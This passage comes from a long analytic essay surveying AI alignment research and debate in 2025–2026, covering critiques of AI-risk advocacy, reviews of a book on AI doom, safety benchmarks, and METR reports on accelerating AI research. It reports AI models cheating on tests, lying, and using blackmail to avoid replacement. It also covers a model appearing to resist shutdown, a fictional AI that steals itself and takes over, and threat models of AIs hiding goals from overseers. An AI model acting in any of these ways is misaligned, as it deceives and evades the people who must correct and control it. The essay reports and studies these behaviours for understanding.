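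None of the recent counts systematically covers forum posts, where much of the field's theory used to appear, so they cannot show whether that work has grown or declined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* included research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic but left out system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of new models. It also found that Google DeepMind published noticeably fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly because the company was keeping results from competitors. A company that did more safety research but published less of it would look less productive in all of these counts.

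Nobody has scored the papers for their relevance to catastrophic risk. The conference survey rated how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale, but a paper can be entirely about safety and still concern a minor danger. A sceptic could count only papers with a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. Those rose from 5 in 2019 to at least 150 in 2026, an increase of at least 30-fold, while papers on subjects other than safety increased about fourfold.

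## The charge that AI risk advocacy defeated itself, 2025

In January 2025 Landau-Taylor, who had been active in the LessWrong community from 2012 until about 2016, argued in *Palladium* magazine that the field's warnings had made AI more dangerous. Counts of papers cannot show whether he was right. He said that the "AI Doomers" had inspired the companies they feared, had no good grounds for thinking superintelligence was close, and were wrong to expect that slowing AI down would make it safer.

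### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Much of his evidence concerns money and personal connections. Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Tallinn also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter at its 2015 conference and helped found OpenAI within months. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment.

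This is good evidence that people who worried about AI helped start the leading companies, but it does not show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google was already investing heavily in deep learning, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. Nobody knows how long Google would have taken to build something similar without competition from OpenAI.

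Landau-Taylor also says little about the companies' safety work. The companies hired alignment teams, whose papers other researchers cite heavily, so the warnings may have sped up alignment research as well as capabilities research. To show that the warnings backfired, he would have to show that faster capabilities research did more harm than the alignment teams did good, and he does not attempt this comparison.

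His most damaging evidence is his recollection of conversations in 2013 with two leading figures, including the head of MIRI. He asked them whether publicity about the danger might lead people to build AI faster. He recalls that both found this entirely plausible and that neither argued that the benefits of publicity would outweigh this risk. Only his account of these conversations is public. Two years earlier, the institute had told Karnofsky that it was reluctant to release research that might help others build AGI. If this recollection of the 2013 conversations is right, the institute was more careful with its research than with its publicity.

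He expected the same thing to happen with governments. If advocates convinced the United States that AI was the key to the future, he wrote, it would fund AI for military purposes instead of stopping it. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay replied that government money might still help alignment more than capabilities. The reader put annual spending on AI safety at $0.1 billion and on capabilities at $200 billion. If a government added $10 billion to each, safety spending would grow about 100-fold and capabilities spending by 5%. But the extra money would help only if researchers could use it well, and Yudkowsky had said in 2022 that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

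### Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

Landau-Taylor thought people who expected superintelligence within five or ten years were relying on intuition. He accepted that superintelligence might be possible, but saw "no good argument for when it might be built". Several readers agreed that many people in the field had copied their forecasts from others.

Not knowing when something will happen is no reason to assume it is far away. One reader pointed out that defences against asteroids are worth building even if nobody knows when the next one will hit. The writer also contradicted himself by saying there was no firm ground for predicting any technological breakthrough, then suggesting that greatly enhancing human intelligence would probably take a century or more. Another reader offered to bet against the longer end of that forecast.

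The readers also disagreed about the newest evidence, OpenAI's reasoning models. One thought these models showed how to build a machine that was superhuman at science and engineering. Another thought they showed only that AI could excel at short, easily checked tasks that required little original thinking.

Events since then have mostly supported the first reader's view. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to find original proofs. Olympiad problems are short, but AI systems have since taken on a substantial amount of AI research, which includes much longer tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and any precise date for one is still a guess. But the essay's claim that there was no particular reason to expect one soon is much harder to defend than it was in January 2025.

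### What more time would be for

Many of the people Landau-Taylor criticised wanted to slow AI down to "buy time". He argued that this would help only if society became better at handling AI, and he thought American institutions were getting worse. He expected the government of 2035 to be less competent than that of 2025. He concluded that a delay might do harm, and that people who feared AI would do better to improve universities, companies and the civil service.

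The most common reply on LessWrong was that he had misunderstood what the time was for. People mostly wanted it for technical research, which accumulates even while institutions decline. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose researchers have a 40% chance of solving alignment before superintelligence arrives, and there is a 60% chance that companies and governments would use the solution properly. The chance of a good outcome is then

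0.40 × 0.60 = 24%.

Suppose a five-year delay raises the chance of a solution to 50%, while worsening institutions reduce the chance of using it properly to 55%. The chance of a good outcome then rises to 27.5%. The delay would do harm only if the chance of proper use fell below 48%.

The reply fails if alignment research is making no progress, so the dispute depends on how productive that research is. The essay says little about this. It does not count papers, review results or discuss what researchers might achieve with another ten years. It even says that the arguments about AI's dangers are strong enough to justify technical research. The essay is useful evidence about the movement's strategy, but it can't support the claim that the technical work was poor or slow.

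A member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, also challenged the claim that nobody could explain how a delay would lead to better decisions. The member argued that an international treaty would require public understanding, monitoring and agreement between governments, so campaigning for one would improve the institutions that had to manage AI. This argument describes what a successful campaign would need, but not how the campaign could get it.

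Even people who fear an AI takeover disagree about whether to slow AI development now. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that he was fairly agnostic but leaned towards thinking that faster progress now was mildly good, because it would alert society earlier and because a shortage of computing power would limit how quickly AI could then improve itself. He did want to slow that later period of self-improvement.

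Landau-Taylor thought the only plan for a delay that made logical sense was Yudkowsky's proposal to halt AI until biotechnology had produced people intelligent enough to align it. He still considered it hopeless. Even on very optimistic assumptions, he expected the technology to take 25 years to develop and the children another 25 to grow up.

His essay also contains evidence that the movement had begun to speak more modestly about itself, even as its public warnings grew more alarming. In 2012 Karnofsky had complained that the institute's supporters thought themselves unusually rational. According to Landau-Taylor, they had largely given up this belief by about 2017, after their training programmes failed to make people much more capable. Effective altruists became less sure of their moral superiority after Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, was arrested for fraud in 2022.

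### Whether a hundred years would be enough

The discussion of Landau-Taylor's essay did address productivity. One participant had come to doubt that researchers could solve alignment even with another 100 years. They thought agent foundations had made real progress, including logical induction, but that ten years of it did not look like a tenth of the work needed. They also thought a roughly 100-fold increase in people working on "alignment" had mostly produced research that avoided the real problem. They guessed that even if they could build up the field slowly and shape its culture, it would have about a 25% chance of success in a century.

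Another participant thought the decade had gone well and listed results that might grow into a science of intelligence:

- an explanation of how minds with limited computing power can still learn general patterns from data
- work on "natural latents", which concerns the concepts that different minds are likely to share
- theories about the algorithms that neural networks learn, some of which had begun to build on each other
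- the idea that a precise description of a process for finding the right goals can itself serve as a specification of those goals

This participant conceded that much of the work on learning patterns was more than ten years old. But they guessed that all the money spent on technical research and governance in 20 years came to less than one year's budget for CERN, the European physics laboratory (about €1.2 billion). They considered the progress very good for such a small field, and were pessimistic only because they did not expect the field to have a hundred years.

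The two largely agreed about what the field had produced, but disagreed about how much of it mattered and whether progress would speed up. If ten years of research had completed 5% of the necessary work, the rest would take another 190 years at the same speed, or a little over 30 if the speed doubled every decade. The number of full-time technical researchers has grown faster than that, but extra people help only if they work on the right problems, which the pessimist doubted.

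Other participants disagreed about the value of the best-known result, logical induction. One called it a work of genius but did not think it was very valuable for alignment. Another thought that it had helped to solve part of the problem as researchers originally described it, and that dismissing it because it did not align an AI was moving the goalposts. Open Philanthropy's advisers had faced much the same question in 2016, and it remained unsettled after nine more years of research.

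### The 2025 book and its reviewers

In September 2025, after MIRI had put public communication ahead of research, Yudkowsky and Soares brought its case to a general audience with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They declined to predict when this might happen, so doubts about timeline forecasts do little to weaken their argument.

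In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the danger by pointing out that engineers build an AI by training a huge set of numbers that nobody can read, not by writing its behaviour line by line. They argue that a system trained to succeed will act as if it wants to succeed. A chess engine, for example, protects its queen because doing so helps it win. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor most advanced AI chips and ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

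*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and security publication Lawfare, is one of the most careful replies. Kraus thinks the book fails to establish how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

He argues that the book relies too much on analogies to show that alignment is difficult. It compares the problem to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where mistakes can be impossible to correct in time. But a different comparison can make alignment look easier. Nuclear weapons, for instance, developed from ordinary explosives, while superintelligence may develop from fairly harmless chatbots. He also thinks near-future AI might be clever enough to help with alignment research without being dangerous.

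A misaligned AI might also fail. Other AI systems could monitor its messages, companies could make it harder to steal, and laboratories could make it harder to create a pathogen. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep the other AI systems on their side. This objection is serious, but it assumes alignment is as hard as they say, which is disputed.

Kraus finds Sable's world implausible. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful regulations. Kraus is right that the leading companies already test their models and publish reports on the results, but a company can run tests and still miss what a system like Sable is hiding.

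Other reviewers disagreed about both the argument and the writing. They included Shariatmadari (2025) in the Guardian (*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*); Collier in Asterisk, a magazine associated with effective altruism (*More Was Possible*); Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in The Times Literary Supplement; and the science writer Adam Becker in The Atlantic.

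| Reviewer | On the argument | On the manner |
|---|---|---|
| Whipple | Credible, with no obvious way to avoid the outcome | Readable, and at times like a thriller |
| Shariatmadari | Worth taking seriously, though disaster is avoidable | Clear |
| Kraus | Possible but unproven | Persuasive prose, too much confidence |
| Marcus | Deeply flawed; the danger is real but much smaller | Thoughtful, entertaining and earnest |
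| Collier | Some premises not fully explained | More accessible than earlier work, but less coherent |
| Becker | Wrong, with no scientific case | Rambling and condescending, but sincere |

Reviewers' opinions of the writing did not reliably match their opinions of the argument. Marcus enjoyed the book but rejected its main conclusion. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that the only question that matters is whether the book is correct. Shariatmadari mentions Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology, but adds that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom "and still be right".

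That is true, but it does not justify the overconfidence. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. A reader could find the book's reasoning worrying and still doubt that anyone has grounds for a figure that high.

The blunt tone was partly deliberate. *Book Review*, an essay by Scott Alexander, describes a disagreement between MIRI and people who favour more gradual measures. MIRI expected the public to respond to a clear message, while the others thought moderation would keep them on good terms with governments, companies and academics. Alexander observes that each side thought the message it considered true was also the more persuasive one. The book became a New York Times bestseller, so the blunt approach could attract attention, but sales do not show how many readers it convinced or whether a milder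 book would have convinced more.

### The objection that the case cannot be tested

The most detailed attack on the book's evidence came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have a commercial interest in faster AI as the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that people worried about AI safety have no standard argument or text for critics to answer. The three treat the book as the closest thing to one.

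Defenders reply that rival theories are normal in a young field, and that optimists also disagree about why AI will be safe. This is a good answer to the suspicion that pessimists chose their conclusion first and found reasons later. But if experts cannot agree on how a catastrophe would happen, that is a reason to be wary of anyone who is nearly certain one will.

Barnett and colleagues also found almost no empirical research in the chapter that explains why AI would become misaligned. The chapter contains a fictional conversation between aliens, about 800 words long, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a similar complaint about thought experiments. Although a popular book does not need to read like a journal article, the best-known public warning apparently made little use of the hundreds of conference papers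 that safety researchers were publishing each year by then.

The book's online appendix does offer real examples, including a Claude model that used blackmail in a test and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are human faults, and that chatbots rarely behave this way. They are right that the examples do not show anything alien. But the distinction is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence with human faults could be a disaster too, as one reader of their essay pointed out.

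Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. When chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this reveals little, because companies trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The comparison is unfair in one way, because friendly behaviour is weaker evidence of good motives when someone has trained a system to produce it, and nobody trained the colleague to bring cookies.

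If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory, they must count its absence as evidence against it. Yudkowsky taught this principle himself in the Sequences. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the theory, and thinks a set of tests has a 90% chance of finding serious misbehaviour if the theory is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Finding misbehaviour should raise their confidence to 60%, and finding none should reduce it to 20%. The theory would be testable if its supporters said in advance how much misbehaviour they expected from systems too weak to take over.

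Defenders of MIRI's view answer that its predictions have already been more accurate than those of people who thought AGI was impossible or that AI would remain a passive tool. They have not been more accurate than those of optimists who also expected powerful AI agents but thought they would be safe. These optimists and the pessimists predicted much the same events up to now, so the optimists' view is no better tested than the pessimists'.

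Barnett and colleagues do offer a reason to prefer the optimists, arguing that training an AI is more like learning than evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every part of a neural network directly. A child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Their argument weakens the book's comparison with evolution, but some children reject what their culture teaches. If a single disobedient superintelligence could kill everyone, developers would need training to be far more reliable than upbringing.

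Barnett and colleagues also expect companies to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by finding and fixing problems in successive versions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they think AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage. They add that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A long middle stage would give developers more chances to notice problems, but fixing them would still mean delaying profitable products. A system capable of resisting correction might also be capable of hiding its faults.

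## Researchers dispute how much of alignment has been solved, 2025 and 2026

Barnett and colleagues thought that language models had become much easier to control, and newer models often score better on safety tests. But a better score may only show that a model has become more capable. For example, a model can improve on a test of truthfulness by knowing more correct answers.

### Whether safety tests measure safety

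In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often general improvements in AI are presented as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then combined each model's 12 scores into a single capability score, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

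Their measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation. If no models are tied, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. The table shows five imaginary models and two safety tests.

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
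|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences for test A add up to 2, so its correlation with capability is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. A company could probably improve its score on test A just by training a bigger model. For test B they add up to 18, which gives a correlation of 0.10, so test B measures something other than general capability.

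Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. They expressed correlations as percentages and counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Safety test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
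| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

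The more capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, because it also improves when a model is right more often. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But on a simple version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

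About half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability. Rising scores on a safety test are therefore poor evidence of progress on alignment unless researchers also report how closely the test tracks capability. Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a safety result even though its correlation with capability was 77%.

However, an improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, even if safety researchers deserve little of the credit. GPQA is also an odd test to criticise, because its creators offered it as a set of hard questions for experiments on supervising AI. Its correlation with capability does not show whether those experiments worked.

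### Two verdicts from Anthropic

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic published assessments of the field within two months of each other. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, was the more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that the problem increasingly looked solvable.

A year earlier, Leike had been nervous. Companies were increasingly training their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. He described his concerns in an internal memo that he later said had not aged well.

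He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as one involving a dark-web shopping assistant, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another AI then judges the conversation. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google had improved too.

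Leike was also encouraged by how easily his team could fix particular faults. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at behaviour such as blackmail, the rate at which its models behaved this way in tests fell to roughly zero and stayed there. This is stronger evidence of progress than a rising score alone, because the improvement followed a specific change and not just an increase in capability.

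Leike concluded that the models' ability to recognise tests explained little of their improvement. When his team removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 especially likely to notice when it was being tested, the model did so less often and behaved better. But the audits cover only situations that somebody thought to test, and in 2026 AI agents from leading companies took several harmful or unauthorised actions that their developers had not intended.

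In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger agreed that current models were mostly well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average person would hold after long reflection, he would probably pick Claude's. He was still very worried, because he thought developers had not yet encountered the problems that might make alignment hard.

| | Leike | Hubinger |
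|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Audit results improved quickly, and simple changes to training worked | The faults found so far were easy to detect, so fixing them reveals little about harder ones |
| Still unsolved | Supervising AI whose work people cannot understand | The same, and preventing AI from learning dangerous long-term goals |
| Next step | Build an AI that can do alignment research as well as people | The same, while people also work on the hardest problems now |
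| Verdict | Increasingly looks solvable | May be as difficult as the Apollo programme |

In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance that each of three possible sources of bad goals would lead to catastrophe: 5–10% for the initial training on large amounts of text, 10–15% for later training that accidentally brings out a malicious character, and 20–25% for training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive might. An AI trained in this last way would have reasons to gather money and power, and to hide its real goals until people stopped checking it.

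By late 2025 he had lowered only the first figure, to 1–5%. He had seen malicious characters, but they were usually obvious because the models wrote their intentions in their reasoning. Companies had done too little long-term training to test his largest worry.

If the three dangers are independent and the other two figures have not changed, his estimates imply that the chance of at least one being catastrophic fell from about 32–43% to about 29–39%. Nearly two years of encouraging results therefore lowered the combined risk only slightly, because they mostly concerned the danger he had thought least likely.

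Leike did not claim that good behaviour today would carry over to superintelligence. He argued that people could leave the task of aligning a superintelligence to an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thought they should be able to check its work, since alignment research is their own speciality. Hubinger thought this was a good plan, but he also thought that aligning the AI researcher might require solving some of the hard problems first, and that a race between companies might leave too little time for the plan to work.

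Neither writer assumed that success would come without effort. Hubinger was confident that researchers could succeed if they only had to train away easily detected faults. One critic replied that they might fail even then unless governments and companies took extinction more seriously. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports a similar view from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk depends heavily on effort. He has written that it could fall to 7% with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.

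### An estimate based on effort

In 2026 a writer who had followed the field since 2009 tried to estimate how much effort alignment would take. The writer started from Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial to impossible, with steam engine safety, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in mathematics in between. The writer then compared the work already done on alignment with the work done on the historical projects.

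| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700–1900 |
| Apollo, including earlier rocketry | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000, with a central figure of 10,000 | 2001–2026 |

Engineers had nearly made steam engines safe in the 1880s, after 10,000 person-years of work. Rocket engineers reached the same total around 1950, when they were still testing captured German missiles and most people would have thought a Moon landing was decades away. The writer thought alignment was between these two stages and guessed that it was 10% to 20% complete.

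That percentage was a judgement about the state of the research, not a calculation. Dividing the effort so far by it gives the total work needed. With the central estimate of 10,000 person-years so far, the total is 50,000 person-years if 20% of the work is done and 100,000 if 10% is done. The table shows how the comparison changes with the estimate of past effort.

| Effort so far | Share of steam engine total | Share of Apollo total | Total needed if 10–20% is done |
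|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 12–24% | 0.1% | 18,000–36,000 |
| 10,000 | 33–67% | 0.3% | 50,000–100,000 |
| 27,000 | 90–180% | 0.8% | 135,000–270,000 |

Alignment looks about as hard as steam engine safety with the lowest figure and roughly nine times as hard with the highest. If the total is instead 67,000 person-years, the middle of the writer's range, the share of the work done would be between 5% and 40%.

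The person-year estimates are very uncertain because the writer got them from chatbots, which started from McAleese's counts of safety researchers and added people he had left out. Given similar instructions, Claude estimated a total of 5,300–8,700 person-years and ChatGPT estimated 12,000–26,000. The writer could not explain the difference.

The estimate also assumes that each year of work brings a similar amount of progress. If alignment depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, most of the work so far may not count as progress. The writer doubted that it does, because safety in other fields has usually come from many layers of precautions. Researchers once worried about how to write human values into a formula, and the writer was encouraged that language models already understand those values quite well. But the writer acknowledged that the danger comes from an AI that understands what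 people want and does not care.

Even this fairly optimistic estimate leaves little time. McAleese's count of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. Finishing alignment would require the total effort ever spent on it to grow fivefold to tenfold, which would take about seven to ten years if that total also doubles every three years. The writer assumed that powerful AI was 5 to 20 years away and wanted alignment finished within about five. Meeting that goal would require the field to grow roughly twice as fast, close to what the writer proposed.

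### What happened to interpretability

Interpretability, the largest topic in the recent conference counts, shows how hard it is to say whether a line of research has succeeded. Hubinger explains that people had high hopes for it because a more capable model can get better at behaving well while people watch, but will not necessarily get better at hiding its thoughts from someone who can read its internal workings.

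A neural network's workings are difficult to read because single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were the most popular solution. They describe the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. In 2024 Anthropic used them to find millions of features in one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. If researchers found an equally clear feature for deception, they might be able to catch a model that was lying.

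Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 the team reported that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of request. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples, and it takes much less computation. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Nanda later said that the most ambitious form of interpretability, a deep and reliable understanding of what an AI is thinking, was probably dead.

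In December the team described a more pragmatic programme. They would start from a problem that mattered for safety, try the simplest method first and measure whether it worked. They had already investigated why a Gemini model sometimes appeared to resist being shut down. They read its written reasoning, changed its instructions and found that the behaviour came from confusion about which instruction took priority. The behaviour stopped once they told the model clearly that shutdown took priority.

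The change fitted what critics had been saying. Dan Hendrycks, one of Ren's co-authors, had argued that May that years of trying to analyze neural networks piece by piece had produced little of practical use. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal of full understanding. He pointed to his team's experiments with small networks that have very few connections, in which they could trace how the network did a simple task.

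The team's results count against sparse autoencoders as a detection tool more than against interpretability as a whole. Linear probes also read a network's internal workings, and Leike reports that Anthropic looked inside its models to estimate how much their awareness of tests mattered. But a method that works on today's models has been shown to work on faults that people can already check. This is only indirect evidence that it will work on the faults they cannot check, which are the ones Hubinger wanted interpretability for.

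### The pace of capabilities

Alignment research could progress steadily and still fall behind AI capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

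Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

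Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which the company said might help other developers. But METR saw that evidence, whereas no independent group had examined MIRI's private research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

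Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not help with the investigation, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on both better software and more computing power. If better software caused most of the acceleration, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
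2. Software improvements depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement through work alone requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much.
3. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary increase is now perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. Both figures are rough, because Cotra used a very simple model and the staff relied on their impressions of their own work.

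A second METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured how long a task AI can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The report added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the tests behind METR's original estimates, in which time horizons had doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in the new tests.

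The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people would take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

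Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completed 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do years of work unaided, but it does not contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated.

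Alignment progress can't be compared directly with these figures because it has no accepted scale. Audit scores come closest, but they measure only how rarely models misbehave in ways that people can recognise. The METR reports do bear on how much time alignment researchers have. If developers needed ten more years to build a superhuman AI at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut that to five, and alignment researchers would have to work twice as fast to finish in time.

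In this case, new evidence increased alarm. Cotra called METR's investigation the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years and noted that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, but said the findings had hardly surprised him. METR's evidence supports their concern about timing but does not show how likely a superintelligence would be to kill people, which depends on how hard alignment is.

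### Whether AI speeds up alignment research

If AI helped alignment research as much as it helps capabilities research, the faster pace would matter less. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all the research code for Leike's team. It also ran most routine experiments, read most transcripts of models' behaviour and searched for misalignment through the automated audits.

Leike cites an informal poll as a rough measure of the AI tools' value. Around the release of Opus 4.5, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep the tools. If a team with 90% of its staff and the tools could do as much as the full team without them, the tools would make each person 1 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11 times as productive. At 75%, the figure is 1.33. Both figures are far below the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported the following autumn. The models had improved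 in between, the two groups answered different questions, and the later figure was not specifically about alignment.

How far the benefit can grow depends on which parts of the research AI can do. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and directly training a system to behave better. He expects experiments to be the easiest to automate, because capabilities researchers need the same skills. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, similarly argues that tasks with a numerical score, such as defending a model against jailbreaks, can safely be given even to an AI people do not trust, because people can check the result. He adds that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

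METR's November tests suggest that AI was much weaker at that kind of decision. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

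Leike's own team had seen the same weakness. It spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise AI on tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. He thought this mattered less than it seemed, because decisions that need good research judgement took up only a small part of his team's time. If those decisions take up 10% of the time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the work takes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so research goes about five times as fast. If they take up 40%, it goes only about twice as fast. The share of time spent on judgement could also rise once experiments become easier to run, because researchers may have many more results to interpret.

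Leike suggested making up for poor judgement by letting models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. A reader of his essay warned that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. If each of three researchers has an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If all three are copies with the same blind spot, it is still 10%. Repeating the work would not reveal such a flaw, so somebody with different weaknesses would have to check it. For now that mostly means people, and their reading speed has not increased tenfold.

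## The public dispute over the field's credibility, autumn 2026

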